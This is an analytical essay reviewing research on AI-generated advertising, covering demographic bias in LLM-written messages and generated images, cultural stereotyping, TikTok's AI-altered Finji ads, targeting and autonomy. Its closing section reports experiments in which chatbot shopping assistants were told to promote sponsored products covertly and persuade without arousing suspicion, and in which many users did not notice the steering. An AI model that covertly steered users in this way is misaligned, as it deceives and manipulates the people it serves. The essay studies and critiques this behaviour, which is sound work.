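A is the number of verbs that give someone control minus the number that do not, divided by the total of the two. M is calculated the same way from words of certainty, such as "will" and "must", and hedges, such as "might" and "could". A message with three high-control verbs and one low-control verb has A = 0.5. If it also has one "will", one "might" and two commands, M is 0 and the commands add 0.2, so the index is 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

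| Model | Certainty (M), to women | Certainty (M), to men | PBI, to women | PBI, to men | p-value for PBI gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.19 | −0.06 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.32 | −0.18 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

The paper's firmest result is that all three models hedged more when writing to women. The overall index differs between women and men clearly for GPT-4o, less clearly for Llama and hardly at all for Mistral. Every model also gave women slightly more commands than men, which does not fit a simple pattern of forceful messages to men and gentle ones to women.

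The index is also rather crude. It counts "shall" as a word of certainty, so a message ending "Shall we?" scores as confident. The printed averages for A, M and commands add up to the index only if A leaves out messages with none of the listed verbs, which for Llama would exclude about five messages in six. Islam says that the index describes wording and does not measure whether anyone changed their mind. A low score is not necessarily a disadvantage, either. If a model tells men that solar panels will save them money and tells women that the panels might, the women get the more accurate message.

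The results for age are harder to use. Islam reports that words such as "kind" and "caring" were most typical of messages to people over 65, but the published table puts the peak at ages 45 to 64. The table also gives these words an odds ratio above 1 for all four age groups in all three models, with values as high as 12. They cannot be much more common in every group than in the others, so the calculation must be wrong. A separate test of formality is more convincing. In the fuller set, every model wrote less formally to people aged 18 to 24 than to any older group, a style many young adults would probably prefer.

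Islam also concludes that adding a region and a theme amplifies the differences. That may be true of vocabulary, but the study calculated the index only for messages that included both, so its results can't show whether the added context raised the index.

A smaller study suggests that something similar happens with products. Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025), in *Towards Equitable AI*, had ChatGPT write roughly 100 slogans for the same savings product for each of 16 groups, and another 100 for "any individual". One slogan for men was "Savings made easy, man-style!", and one for women began "Savings made beautiful." Slogans for women, younger people, people on low incomes and people with less education differed most from the general ones. The word "beautiful" describes nothing about a savings account, so the model must have added it because of an association with women.

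### Which face the model prefers

Pictures raise the same problem, and advertisers use more of them. *The Face of Persuasion* (Aghazadeh and Kovashka, 2025) compared a large collection of real advertisements with pictures that image generators made to convey the same messages. Face-analysis software classified 73% of the people in the real advertisements as White, compared with 43% to 70% in the generated ones, so the generated advertisements were more racially varied. But men made up 64% of the people in the real advertisements, compared with 75% in those from DALL·E 3 and 84% in those from AuraFlow.

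Aghazadeh and Kovashka then tested whether a person's race affects how persuasive models judge an advertisement to be. They generated an advertisement showing a White person and used software to replace that person with someone of another race, leaving everything else unchanged, for six versions in all. GPT-4o compared the versions in pairs and chose the more persuasive one. The version with a White person took 27.4% of the wins, where an equal share would be 16.7%. If every pair was compared equally often, no version could take more than a third of the wins, so 27.4% would mean that the White version won about four in five of its comparisons. Two other models that can read images, QwenVL and InternVL, also favoured it, with 22.0% and 18.5%. In one comparison, InternVL chose a White woman over a Black woman because the picture seemed "more elegant".

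However, the White version was always the original, and the others were edited from it. Editing can make a picture slightly less sharp or natural, which may have affected the models' judgments along with the person's race. A fairer test would start from each of the six races in turn. Aghazadeh and Kovashka also had models judge written descriptions of the pictures, where editing leaves fewer traces, and in that test the White person won least often. That would support the idea that editing affected the picture results, but the published figures for the descriptions are probably wrong, because the percentages do not add up to 100 and the same run of four numbers appears for two different models.

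Only models rated persuasiveness in this experiment, so it doesn't measure what people prefer. The result still matters because companies increasingly use models to score advertisements before people see them, as Baidu does. If such a model gives higher scores to ads with White faces, it can filter out the other versions before any customer can click on them.

### Crescents, dragons and the Eiffel Tower

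Aghazadeh and Kovashka tried to tailor advertisements to particular countries. Image generators given only a country's name tended to produce much the same picture for every culture, and did worst with cultures under-represented in the data. Their method, CulGen, adds material from existing advertisements while the generator turns random noise into a picture over many steps. In the early steps, the generator receives only the message, for example that a beer is as light as a feather. In the middle steps, CulGen adds visual elements from three advertisements for the target country, and in the late steps it also adds one of those advertisements as an example to follow.

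The test used 100 messages and five countries: China, France, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and Mexico. Another model scored how well each picture matched the message and how well it matched the country's name.

| Method | Message score | Country score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, country named in prompt | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| AuraFlow, country named in prompt | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| CulGen | 0.69 | 0.81 |
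| CulGen, cultural elements from the early steps | 0.52 | 0.83 |

Compared with the best ordinary generator on each measure, CulGen had a higher country score (0.81 against 0.66) but a lower message score (0.69 against 0.78). It raised the country score largely by using symbols: a crescent, palms and towers for the Emirates, dragons with red and yellow for China, and the Eiffel Tower for France. When CulGen added the cultural elements from the early steps, the country score rose slightly further, but the picture lost much of its message.

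The country score measures how easily a model can tell which country a picture refers to. Stereotypes score very well because they are, by definition, instantly recognisable. A photograph of an ordinary kitchen in Lyon would probably score lower for "France" than one of the Eiffel Tower, although more French people cook in kitchens like that than live near the tower.

One published example shows that an advertisement can be recognizably from a culture without respecting it. The two messages illustrated were for a beer and a deodorant, and the picture for the Emirates, which includes a crescent, appears to be the beer advertisement. A symbol of Islam raises that picture's country score, but to a Muslim who does not drink, the picture uses a symbol of her religion to advertise something her religion forbids. CulGen had information about what things from the Emirates look like, but none about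 what people there think they ought not to do.

Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn from Cultural Theory* that this gap is common. They reviewed 35 papers on images and culture, and found that the datasets behind such work often reduce culture to naming things such as foods and clothes. One dataset includes questions about what a Filipino rice cake is called and when people sell it, but not about who usually makes it or whether it has religious significance. They also recall the critic Roland Barthes's analysis of a pasta advertisement, in which tomatoes, a string bag and the colours of the Italian flag together convey "Italianicity". The advertisement was French and relied on what French shoppers already believed about Italy, and Barthes thought that an Italian would hardly notice the effect.

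Aghazadeh and Kovashka themselves warn against exaggerating cultural symbols. Four annotators, from China, India and the Middle East, compared pairs of pictures and generally judged that CulGen's picture targeted the country better. This is some evidence that people as well as models recognise the symbols. But the annotators had to choose one picture from each pair, so they could not reject both, and they were not asked whether either was offensive.

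### Synthetic people and the groups they stand for

Suppose the furniture shop's software generates a picture of a grandmother in a headscarf pouring tea beside the sofa. She does not exist, so nobody has lost privacy or been underpaid for the photograph, but it is less clear whether the picture can still wrong someone.

Two marketing scholars, Jonathan Schroeder and Janet Borgerson, worked out a way to answer this question for photographs long before image generators existed. In *An ethics of representation for international marketing* (2005), they argue that advertising should not be treated purely as persuasion, because it also teaches viewers what kinds of people there are. In *Marketing, bad faith, and responsibility* (2011), Borgerson gives the example of travel, where our ideas about the people who live in a distant place may come largely from marketing. On this view, an advertisement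 can harm people who never see it and are not its intended buyers.

Schroeder and Borgerson identify four conventions that deserve suspicion. The Open University's *The ethics of sexualised images in marketing communications* explains them in teaching material on sexualised advertising:

- *Face-ism* is the habit of giving men's faces more prominence than women's.
- *Idealisation* shows bodies that almost nobody has.
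- *Exoticisation* draws attention to skin colour, dress or appearance as signs of difference.
- *Exclusion* leaves out some groups altogether, such as poor people and minorities.

All four apply to synthetic people, and some apply more strongly. A generated body has no natural limits, so idealising it takes no effort. Exoticisation describes the pictures with crescents and dragons fairly well. Psychologists measure face-ism by dividing the height of the face by the height of the visible body, so software could check for it automatically.

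A real model can refuse a costume or complain about a pose. If the picture instead shows a synthetic Muslim grandmother, there is no model who might be wronged, but also none who might object. The picture still portrays Muslim grandmothers to viewers, and it can be made without any member of that group taking part at any stage.

Exclusion is now the easiest of the four problems to fix, since an advertiser can generate any mixture of faces. The Open University observes that diversity in advertising is often there to attract attention to itself. A company that employs no Black people can now fill its advertisements with synthetic Black employees, which is more misleading than the old exclusion, because that gave a roughly accurate impression of who was missing from its staff.

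Under the four conventions, whether an advert exoticises a woman in a headscarf depends largely on what she is doing in it. If she is comparing two fabric samples, or is annoyed because the sofa will not fit through the door, she is a customer who wears a headscarf. The shop is using her religion as decoration if she is there to make the room look warm and traditional. A critic could object that the conventions leave an advertiser no way to behave well, since a shop is guilty of exclusion if it omits Muslims and of exoticisation if it includes a woman in a headscarf. This objection unfairly treats the framework as a rule about headscarves.

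Another objection is that a single advertisement is too trivial to matter. The usual answer is that stereotypes gain their force through repetition. This answer is stronger for persuasion systems, because when a picture proves effective, the system will show it again and make more like it. Schroeder and Borgerson's argument, however, is about what images mean, and they did not measure how much harm the images do. The next section discusses how such images affect the people they portray.

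### The Finji advertisements

In February 2026 the small games publisher Finji accused TikTok of altering its advertisements with generative AI. Finji was promoting *Usual June*, a game whose heroine, June, is a Black woman. According to Kotaku, which relays a report by the games site IGN, one advertisement gave June a bikini bottom, impossibly large hips and thighs, and over-the-knee boots. She looks nothing like this in the game. IGN saw screenshots of the advertisements.

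Engadget's *Tunic publisher claims TikTok ran 'racist, sexist' AI ads* reports that Finji learned about the altered ads from followers of its TikTok account. The publisher said it had switched off TikTok's AI options and could not see or edit the altered versions. Outlook Respawn's *Finji Alleges TikTok Ran Racist GenAI Ads Without Consent* (2026) adds that IGN reviewed support screenshots showing two of these options disabled. TikTok pointed to a separate advertising format and offered Finji a way to request an opt-out, but did not guarantee approval. *AI-generated ads raise fresh concerns over racist online content* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that TikTok also disputed parts of Finji's account.

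TikTok has not explained publicly why June changed in this way. The software may have learned that sexualised pictures attract clicks, or the image generator may have drawn on stereotypes of Black women in its training data. A better objective would help with the first problem, and better training data with the second. In either case, Finji had designed June as an individual, and the software turned her into a stereotype without anyone at Finji seeing the result.

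Ramesh also describes an AI-generated video that circulated on YouTube in July 2026 as an advertisement for a self-improvement app called RiseGuide. It contained racist imagery and mocked people's accents. The video is weaker evidence because nobody has confirmed who made it, and a person may have asked for that content.

### The case for adapting the message

An advertisement shown unchanged to everyone still reflects a particular culture. In the collection that Aghazadeh and Kovashka studied, 10,335 of 13,172 advertisements, or 78%, appeared to target the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia. (The paper misprints this as 0.78%.) About 2,600 appeared to target 88 other countries. A generator trained on such a collection and given no instruction about culture will mostly produce advertisements suited to those four countries.

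Even the "general" slogans in the savings study reflect a particular view of why people save. "Save Smarter, Achieve More!" is based on the assumption that people save to get ahead. Someone who saves for her parents' pilgrimage, or because her brothers will need the money, might find the slogan odd. People who share the assumption are unlikely to notice it.

Some adaptation is useful. A Spanish speaker understands loan terms better in Spanish, and a family that eats on the floor has little use for a picture of a dining table. If the shop also sells the sofa for cash or in interest-free instalments, customers who avoid interest need to know that. The shop can include both options in every advertisement without guessing anyone's religion, which also helps people who avoid debt for other reasons.

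Changes of this kind give people information they can act on. Adding a crescent to the picture gives them none, and it depends on the customer being labelled correctly. The distinction is not perfectly clear, since some customers are glad to see people who look like them, and a shop that showed only White families would be sending other customers a message about whom it serves. But an advertiser who has to guess at a group's commitments does less harm by offering a choice than by claiming to share those commitments.

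### What review by members of the group can add

Many people first suggest letting members of a group check advertisements that address or depict it. There is little evidence on how well this works for generated advertising. Aghazadeh and Kovashka planned to ask people in the countries they targeted which uses of cultural symbols are welcome, but their published test used only the four annotators. Neither Islam nor Yilmaz and Ashqar asked the intended recipients what they thought of the messages. A proper test would put half of a set of advertisements through this review, then ask other members of the group to judge the whole set without knowing which advertisements had been reviewed.

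Reviewers would probably catch gross errors, such as the crescent on the beer advertisement. They are less able to approve something on behalf of a whole group, because its members differ, which is also why a label cannot describe them all. Four devout Muslim reviewers may reject a credit offer that another Muslim would gladly accept, and a less devout panel may approve a picture that offends others in the group. A platform should therefore take a reviewer's specific objection more seriously than a panel's approval. It would also have to review the pictures its software actually shows, which even the advertiser could not access in Finji's case.

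## How appeals to identity affect what people want

An advertisement that treats someone as a devoted mother or a sophisticated eater may simply reach a person who already sees herself that way. It may also strengthen that self-image and make her want things that fit it. The second effect is more troubling, because a seller that helped create a desire cannot defend its advertising just by saying that it gives people what they want.

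### Advertisements as labels

In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) tested whether an advertisement can implicitly label the person who sees it. People who know that software chose an advertisement for them because of their browsing may take it as a judgement about what kind of person they are, which the researchers call an *implied social label*. Psychologists already knew that explicit labels can change behaviour. In a classic study that the researchers describe in The Conversation, people who were called charitable after donating were more likely to donate again.

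In one of the four experiments, 188 college students spent ten minutes online and then saw an advertisement for an invented restaurant, Eatery 21, that offered "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), every student saw the same advertisement, but the researchers told one group that it was based on their browsing and another that it was based on details such as their age and gender. They gave the third group no reason for the advertisement.

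Students in the browsing group were more likely than the others to say the advertisement implied sophisticated tastes in food. They were also more likely to say they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. Students who thought the advertisement reflected their age and gender were no more likely to say they would buy the coupon than those who had heard no explanation.

Since the wording was identical, the difference must come from what the students believed about why they were seeing it. The size of the effect is less certain. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 63 students, which is enough to reliably detect only differences of around half a standard deviation or more. Studies this small often miss small effects and overestimate the ones they find.

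Oetting describes the other three experiments in *How Targeted Ads Change the Way We Think About Ourselves*. Students who believed that their browsing had prompted an advertisement for a luxury watch rated themselves as more sophisticated. An advertisement for an environmentally friendly speaker made people feel "greener" and more willing to donate to an environmental charity. Wanting a speaker doesn't explain the greater willingness to donate, which suggests that the advertisement changed people's view of themselves as well as their opinion of the product.

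In the last experiment, an advertisement that presented hot chocolate as a drink for the outdoors had no effect on people with no interest in outdoor activities. But an advertisement accurately aimed at people who dislike the outdoors could make them feel even less outdoorsy. So the label has to be plausible, and it seems to work by strengthening something a person already half believes about herself.

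This is partly reassuring, since an advertisement can't turn just anyone into an environmentalist. But it also means that labels will affect more people as profiling becomes more accurate. If a label makes a woman feel greener and she then clicks on more green products, the system will show her more of them, which could strengthen the label's effect. Testing this would require following people for months.

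The effect also requires people to know that their browsing led to the advertisement. Oetting cites surveys from the mid-2010s in which 6% to 37% of people recognised the small blue triangle that marks such advertisements. Many people now probably assume that software picks what they see, but a vague assumption may have less effect than a researcher's explicit statement about a particular advertisement.

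The closest thing to a replication is a master's thesis, *Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020). Petro told some students that a new system had chosen advertisements using their Instagram data, and told others that the system had failed to read the data and picked at random. In fact, Petro had deleted the data. The main advertisement was for ClassPass, a fitness app, with either a flattering or an unflattering caption. All 120 students, including a group that saw no advertisements, then rated how happy they were with their appearance.

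The ratings depended on the combination of caption and supposed personalisation (p < 0.05). Petro takes this as some support for the idea that unflattering personalised advertisements can temporarily change how people see themselves, but the support is weak. Students who were told that the system chose the advertisement for them did not find it clearly more personal than the others did (4.05 against 3.70 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.20). The explanation made a difference with the flattering caption (4.38 with it and 3.33 without) but not with the unflattering one. Perhaps people more readily believe that an advertisement is about them when it flatters them. Fewer than half of the 298 students who began the study handed over their data, so many of the most privacy-conscious had probably dropped out.

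### Labels that people resist

Bhattacharjee, Berger and Menon (2014), in *When Identity Marketing Backfires*, found that a direct statement about identity is likely to sell less than a hint. They distinguish messages that merely refer to an identity, such as "DirecTV. All the sports you love, all in one place", from messages that make the purchase a condition of having it, such as "If you call yourself a sports fan, you gotta have DirecTV!"

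First, 59 marketing executives chose a headline aimed at "green" consumers for Charlie's Soap, a real but unfamiliar cleaning product. They also predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely such consumers would be to buy the soap after seeing each headline.

| Headline | Executives who chose it | Predicted likelihood of purchase |
|---|---|---|
| "The only good choice for green consumers!" | 47.5% | 5.12 |
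| "A good choice for green consumers" | 33.9% | 4.67 |
| "A good choice for consumers" | 18.6% | 3.22 |

The executives were wrong about the first headline. In the experiments, consumers were less likely to buy after seeing explicit messages like it than after seeing messages that only mentioned the identity, even though the explicit ones made the connection clearer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute this to people's need for *agency*, the sense that they are acting by their own choice. Someone may buy eco-friendly soap partly to express that she cares about the environment. If the ad says that people who care about the environment must buy it, her purchase looks more like obedience than self-expression.

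A simpler explanation for the soap result is that people may not have believed "the only good choice", which is a much stronger claim than "a good choice". The experiment partly tests this. Before showing each of 243 people one of the three headlines, the researchers asked some to write about themselves as a friend of the environment and others to write about being a friend to their peers. Disbelief should put off both groups, whereas a threat to self-expression should matter only to people who are thinking of themselves as green, the group in which Bhattacharjee and colleagues predicted the backlash.

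Esade's later *Calculators for women?* similarly reports that people avoid products when marketing seems to push them into a category, although the reaction is weaker when the marketing addresses several groups or the category seems necessary.

These findings are compatible with those of Summers and colleagues. The woman who sees an advertisement for a green speaker draws her own conclusion about herself, so she doesn't feel pressured. Similarly, the furniture shop would probably do better with a picture of a crowded living room than with "Real hosts own this sofa". Many human marketers would apparently choose the blunter slogan, but a persuasion system that tests both on real customers would probably drop it and keep the appeals to identity that people don't recognize as appeals.

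### Matching the message to a personality

Advertisers can also adapt a message to someone's personality without mentioning it. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested this for two traits that psychologists commonly measure. *Openness* is roughly a liking for new ideas and experiences, and *neuroticism* is a tendency towards worry and other unpleasant emotions.

The first study used advertisements for an invented phone called the Xphone. GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, wrote a one-line advertisement for each trait, and human-written lines for the same traits came from earlier research. Each of 400 people in the United States rated one of the four advertisements on a five-point scale and later answered a personality questionnaire.

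| Advertisement | Purchase intention, people with the trait | Purchase intention, people without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, by GPT-3.5 | 4.14 | 3.69 | 0.02 |
| Openness, by a person | 4.33 | 3.68 | 0.05 |
| Neuroticism, by GPT-3.5 | 3.77 | 4.15 | 0.27 |
| Neuroticism, by a person | 3.74 | 4.00 | 0.54 |

Matching advertisements to personality seems to have helped for openness but not for neuroticism. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that an advertisement echoing an anxious person's worries without offering safety makes that person defensive.

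However, each row compares two groups of people who read the same advertisement, and the study did not include an ordinary advertisement for comparison. People high in openness may be keener on any new phone, and anxious people less keen, which would produce the same pattern even if matching advertisements to personality had no effect. The result for neuroticism is also little reassurance about the lonely man, because he saw his advertisement at a bad moment and not in a paid survey about a phone.

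The second study no longer personalised the advertisements. It used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 for the text and an image generator for the pictures. Each of 800 people saw two Xphone advertisements, one by AI and one by a person, that used the same general principle of persuasion. Overall, 59.1% preferred the AI version. The share was 63.0% for appeals to authority, 62.5% for appeals to popularity and 59.5% for appeals to reason, but close to even, at 51.5%, for appeals to scarcity such as "limited time only".

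These figures generalize less well than a sample of 800 participants might suggest. Everyone assigned to a principle apparently saw the same pair of advertisements, so the study compares only four AI advertisements with four human ones, and different advertisements might have produced a different result. The study also measures only which advertisement people preferred. Participants could not buy the phone, and someone can prefer one advertisement to another without wanting the product.

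In Meguellati and colleagues' study, people who correctly identified the AI versions as AI split almost evenly, 235 for the AI version and 232 for the human one. The paper reports that the AI versions kept their advantage in this group, but it compares the group's 50.3% AI share with the human advertisements' 40.9% share in the whole sample. Among people who guessed wrongly, 71.5% chose the AI version. The gap between the groups may reflect a bias against AI, but people guessed the origin after choosing, so some may have assumed that a machine made whichever advertisement they liked less.

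### How much personalisation adds

The two Xphone studies can't show whether general appeals work better than personalised ones, because they used different models, pictures and measures of success. A proper test would compare a personalised message with a good general one.

The evidence that Meguellati and colleagues review is mixed. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that political messages from GPT-3 changed people's attitudes, but that personalised messages were only modestly more persuasive than a well-written general one. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was about as persuasive as political campaign professionals, and that aligning its persona with the audience helped only a little on average. But Matz and colleagues found in four studies that ChatGPT's messages worked better when they fitted the reader's psychological profile. Salvi and colleagues found that when GPT-4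 had demographic information about the person it was debating, it was more persuasive than a human opponent about two thirds of the time. That figure compares GPT-4 with a human, so it does not show how much the demographic information contributed.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the quality of the general messages, since a tailored message can easily beat a dull one. Much of this research also concerns politics, where people already have firm opinions. It mostly tests changes in wording, but an advertiser can also use what it knows about a customer to choose what to show her and when. Showing a small sofa to someone with a small flat is bound to help, whatever her personality, and so is showing it in the week she moves.

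This evidence suggests that personalised wording has only a small average benefit over a good general message. But a small average can hide a large effect on a few people. For example, a line about friends might have no effect on most readers but a strong effect on a lonely man.

### Whether created wants count

Even a small influence on what people want raises the question of whether the resulting desire is really theirs. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith gave the best-known version of this worry in *The Affluent Society* (1958). The usual reason for producing more goods is that people want them. Galbraith argued that producers in a rich country create many of the wants they satisfy, partly through advertising. He called this the *dependence effect*. If people would not have wanted a product without the effort to sell it, satisfying the want is poor evidence that the product was worth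 making. If the furniture shop's advertising made a customer feel the lack of a sofa, the shop could not count her relief at owning one as a benefit.

Friedrich Hayek, also an economist, replied in 1961 that the conclusion does not follow. Apart from basic needs such as food and shelter, people learn nearly all their wants from living among others. Nobody is born wanting to hear a string quartet, and people could want one only after somebody had composed it. If learned wants mattered less, most of human culture would matter less too. Hayek accepted that producers try to shape tastes, but thought each producer was only one influence among many and could not determine what people want.

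Hayek is right that a desire can come from outside a person and still be worth satisfying, but some ways of producing desires are better than others. A composer lets people hear the music and find out whether they like it, whereas the line about friends works on the lonely man by suggesting that a sofa will bring visitors. Hayek's point about competing influences also needs some adjustment, since a large platform chooses among thousands of sellers' appeals and learns which ones work on whom. Still, the small gain in clicks in Meta's field test suggests that such a platform is far from determining what people want.

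### Arrington's defence and Crisp's attack

Philosophers have tried to define when a desire is a person's own. Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Manipulation* reconstructs the main exchange, which began when Robert Arrington defended advertising in 1982. Arrington used Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin's distinction between a *first-order desire*, which is a desire for something, such as a cola, and a *second-order desire*, which is a desire about one's desires, such as a smoker's wish not to crave cigarettes. On this view, a first-order desire is autonomous if it agrees with the person's second-order desires.

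Most desires that come from advertising meet this standard. Arrington's evidence was that he often bought the same products repeatedly without regret. He also denied that advertisers control anyone. He thought that controlling an action requires bringing about all the conditions necessary for it, and a cola company does not make its customers thirsty.

Roger Crisp attacked this defence in 1987. He pointed out that many people have a second-order desire not to be manipulated by others without their knowledge and for no good reason. A desire that an advertiser creates in that way conflicts with this second-order desire, however much the buyer likes cola. Crisp also argued that if an advertisement works by linking cola to an unconscious wish for youth, the buyer cannot weigh that wish when she decides, so her choice is neither rational nor free. As for control, he imagined an evil genius who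 makes someone dance a jig by exploiting a desire the victim already has. The genius clearly controls the dancer, even though he did not create every condition for the dance.

The jig example is a good answer to Arrington's demanding definition of control. The argument about unconscious wishes is weaker because it assumes that advertisements really work through such wishes. One of Crisp's examples was a cinema that supposedly sold more snacks by flashing messages too briefly for anyone to notice, but Aylsworth points out that the original study was a hoax. The experiments on implied labels offer better evidence of an influence that people may miss. Participants knew about the supposed targeting but presumably did not notice the advertisement changing how sophisticated they felt.

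The repeat purchases that Arrington cites do not settle the matter either. Richard Lippke argued in 1989 that advertising promotes a whole way of life based on buying things, and so shapes the second-order desires people use to judge their other desires. An implied label can do this on a small scale. If an advertisement makes a woman feel more environmentally conscious, she will judge her new desire for an eco-friendly speaker by slightly greener standards, and is more likely to approve of it.

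### Strong evaluation

Andrew Sneddon took this concern further in 2001, using the philosopher Charles Taylor's concept of *strong evaluation*. This means judging which desires are worth having, including whether one's whole idea of a good life is right. A person who asks whether she can afford both a sofa and a holiday is only weighing two desires, but she is making a strong evaluation if she asks whether she wants to be someone who cares this much about her living room. A believer who thinks it wrong to borrow at interest is also judging whether a desire is worth having, which is one reason her rule differs from a dislike of debt.

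Sneddon says that doing this well requires openness to other ways of living and a rich enough language to describe them, and thinks advertising damages both. People may be free to refuse the product in any one advertisement, but advertisements together make it harder to imagine a good life that does not depend on buying things.

Anne Cunningham objected in 2003 that this sets the standard too high, since few people actively question the meaning of their lives. The standard also seems to imply that a committed Catholic lacks autonomy, because someone who has accepted a system of belief has little reason to look outside it. Cunningham added that believing in capitalism can be an authentic part of who someone is.

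Aylsworth thinks that this partly misreads Sneddon, and I agree. Autonomy comes in degrees, and Sneddon can say that it requires people to be able to question their lives without having to do so constantly. A Catholic who keeps her faith but could reconsider it has that ability. However, Sneddon's argument still lacks evidence that advertising weakens this ability. None of the experiments described above measured anything like openness to other ways of living.

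### The historical test

Aylsworth's own proposal is based on how a desire developed. It comes from the philosopher John Christman, who set out three conditions in 1991. First, the person did not resist the process that formed the desire, or would not have resisted it if she had paid attention to it. Second, nothing inhibited her reflection on the process. Third, that reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

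This test allows some influence that bypasses reasoning. Aylsworth gives the example of Samantha, who asks a hypnotist to help her stop smoking and does not care how. The hypnotist may succeed by exploiting an unconscious fear, but Samantha would accept the process, so her new desire not to smoke can be her own. Aylsworth thinks Crisp's argument wrongly condemns such cases. In another example, Maya buys things she doesn't need because a social media site used a psychological profile to exploit her unconscious fears. She would have resisted if she had understood what was happening, so her desires fail the test.

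The result of the test is less obvious for the woman who sees the green speaker, decides that she must be environmentally conscious and begins to want it. Suppose she learns how this desire arose. If she has spent months reading about climate change, she may say that the advertisement reminded her of something true, and the desire passes the test. It fails if she is annoyed that a speaker company used her conscience to make a sale. The same advertisement can therefore produce the same desire in two people and be compatible with the autonomy of only one of them.

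Her answer may also depend on how accurately she understood the targeting. A participant who learned that the targeting in the experiments was fictitious would have a good reason to reject the desire, since it rested on a false belief about why she saw the advertisement. Real systems can produce a milder version of this mistake. The woman thinks the system identified her as environmentally conscious, but it may only have found that people with similar click histories buy this speaker. If she knew that it had not assessed her values, the advertisement might no longer affect how she sees herself.

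Changes in self-image also create a problem for the test, because the advertisement has already changed the person who reflects on the process. One solution is to ask what she would have said beforehand, but people often come to value things they would once have resisted, as when a bored teenager learns to love the music a teacher made him listen to. Judging every desire by a person's earlier standards would rule out much of what Hayek rightly defended.

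Aylsworth concludes that most manipulative advertising fails the test, since few people would accept a company's profit as a good reason to shape their desires. Aylsworth may underestimate how much people tolerate. People know that a furniture shop wants to make money, and many still do not mind it showing the sofa in a beautiful room. A platform could find out more by explaining to a sample of customers how it chose and worded an advertisement, then asking whether they still want the product.

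### Whether personalised advertising is a greater threat

Several authors think that personalised advertising threatens autonomy more than general advertising does. Holmen (2023) sets out their arguments in *Is it getting too personal?* and rejects them. Holmen compares a retailer who emails random people about a bread maker with one who emails only people whose data suggest they will buy it.

Herschel and Miori object that the second retailer presumes to know what people want without their consent. Holmen responds with the example of a shoe shop assistant who has seen a customer buy laced shoes several times and offers him laces with a new pair. The assistant has predicted the customer's preferences without his consent, but Holmen thinks the assistant surely did nothing wrong, and sees no relevant difference when an algorithm makes the prediction.

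Paterson and colleagues, and separately Mik, object that personalised advertisements narrow people's choices by hiding alternatives. Holmen replies that nobody has full information about the alternatives, so autonomy can't require it. An advertisement for one shampoo also leaves the customer free to buy another. It could reduce her practical choices if it made her believe there were no other shampoos, but it might equally tell her about a product she didn't know existed.

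Holmen is right about the shampoo, but the shoe shop example is less convincing, because the customer can easily see what the shop assistant knows and how he used it. The woman who sees the speaker doesn't know which of her thousands of clicks led the system to show it to her, or whether the system grouped her with worried people or with rich ones. She therefore has less chance to resist a process she would reject, which matters a good deal on the historical test. A platform could reduce this difference by telling her why it showed her the speaker, if it can explain this in terms she understands.

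An advertisement can also change how a person sees herself, without any secrecy, if she believes it was chosen because of her own behaviour. A billboard gives a passer-by no such information about herself. In the restaurant experiment, even telling people that an advertisement was chosen using their age and gender did not have this effect. A shop assistant can do the same thing by telling a customer that she looks like a hiker, but software can do it to millions of people and keep using the labels that lead to sales.

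Personalised advertising is probably a greater threat than general advertising to people's choice of a particular product, though the evidence suggests that the difference is small for most people. Sneddon's concern about the capacity to question a whole way of life applies at least as much to general advertising. If everyone sees the same pictures of comfortable homes full of new furniture, the pictures can influence what a whole society thinks a good home looks like without anyone being profiled.

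## Persuasion inside a conversation and what "Sponsored" labels achieve

A person can see where a banner advertisement ends and the article begins, and can scroll past the advertisement or install software that blocks it. But when a chatbot recommends products, the same model interprets the question, picks the products and describes each of them, including the ones nobody has paid to promote.

Suppose a woman asks a shopping assistant for a sofa and a way to pay for it. The furniture shop offers a loan with interest and an interest-free plan, and a lender has paid to promote the loan. The assistant spends four warm sentences on how well the loan fits her budget, then adds that an interest-free plan is also available, though approval can take time. All of this may be true, but if she is a Muslim customer whose religious commitments forbid paying interest, the assistant has told her least about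 the only offer she can accept.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) lists things a chatbot can do that a banner or a ranked list mostly cannot: ask questions and use the answers, suggest needs the customer hadn't mentioned, and find a new argument when she hesitates. In the paper's invented dialogue, a customer who wants a leather bag ends up with a more expensive fabric bag and a laptop sleeve. Good salespeople do all of this too, but their customers know whom they work for.

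Their experiment was an early test that used a GPT-4 shopping assistant and a hypothetical choice between two products. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had pushed the other product. About 39% did not notice the steering, and it had a significant effect even on those who noticed it.

### The e-book experiment

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran a larger and more realistic test. They recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. (The researchers learned only after collecting the data that they could not deliver the books, and paid people the price instead.)

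Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average. Someone unaffected by the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

The shop had five versions. One was an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. In the other four, participants talked to one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2 or GPT-5.2. The model showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored. In the "placement" version, the sponsored book came first, with its usual catalogue description. In the "persuasion" version, the model was told to push the sponsored book strongly and never to admit it. In the "labelled" version, the model still pushed the sponsored book, but the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label. In the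 "subtle" version, the model had to persuade without arousing suspicion.

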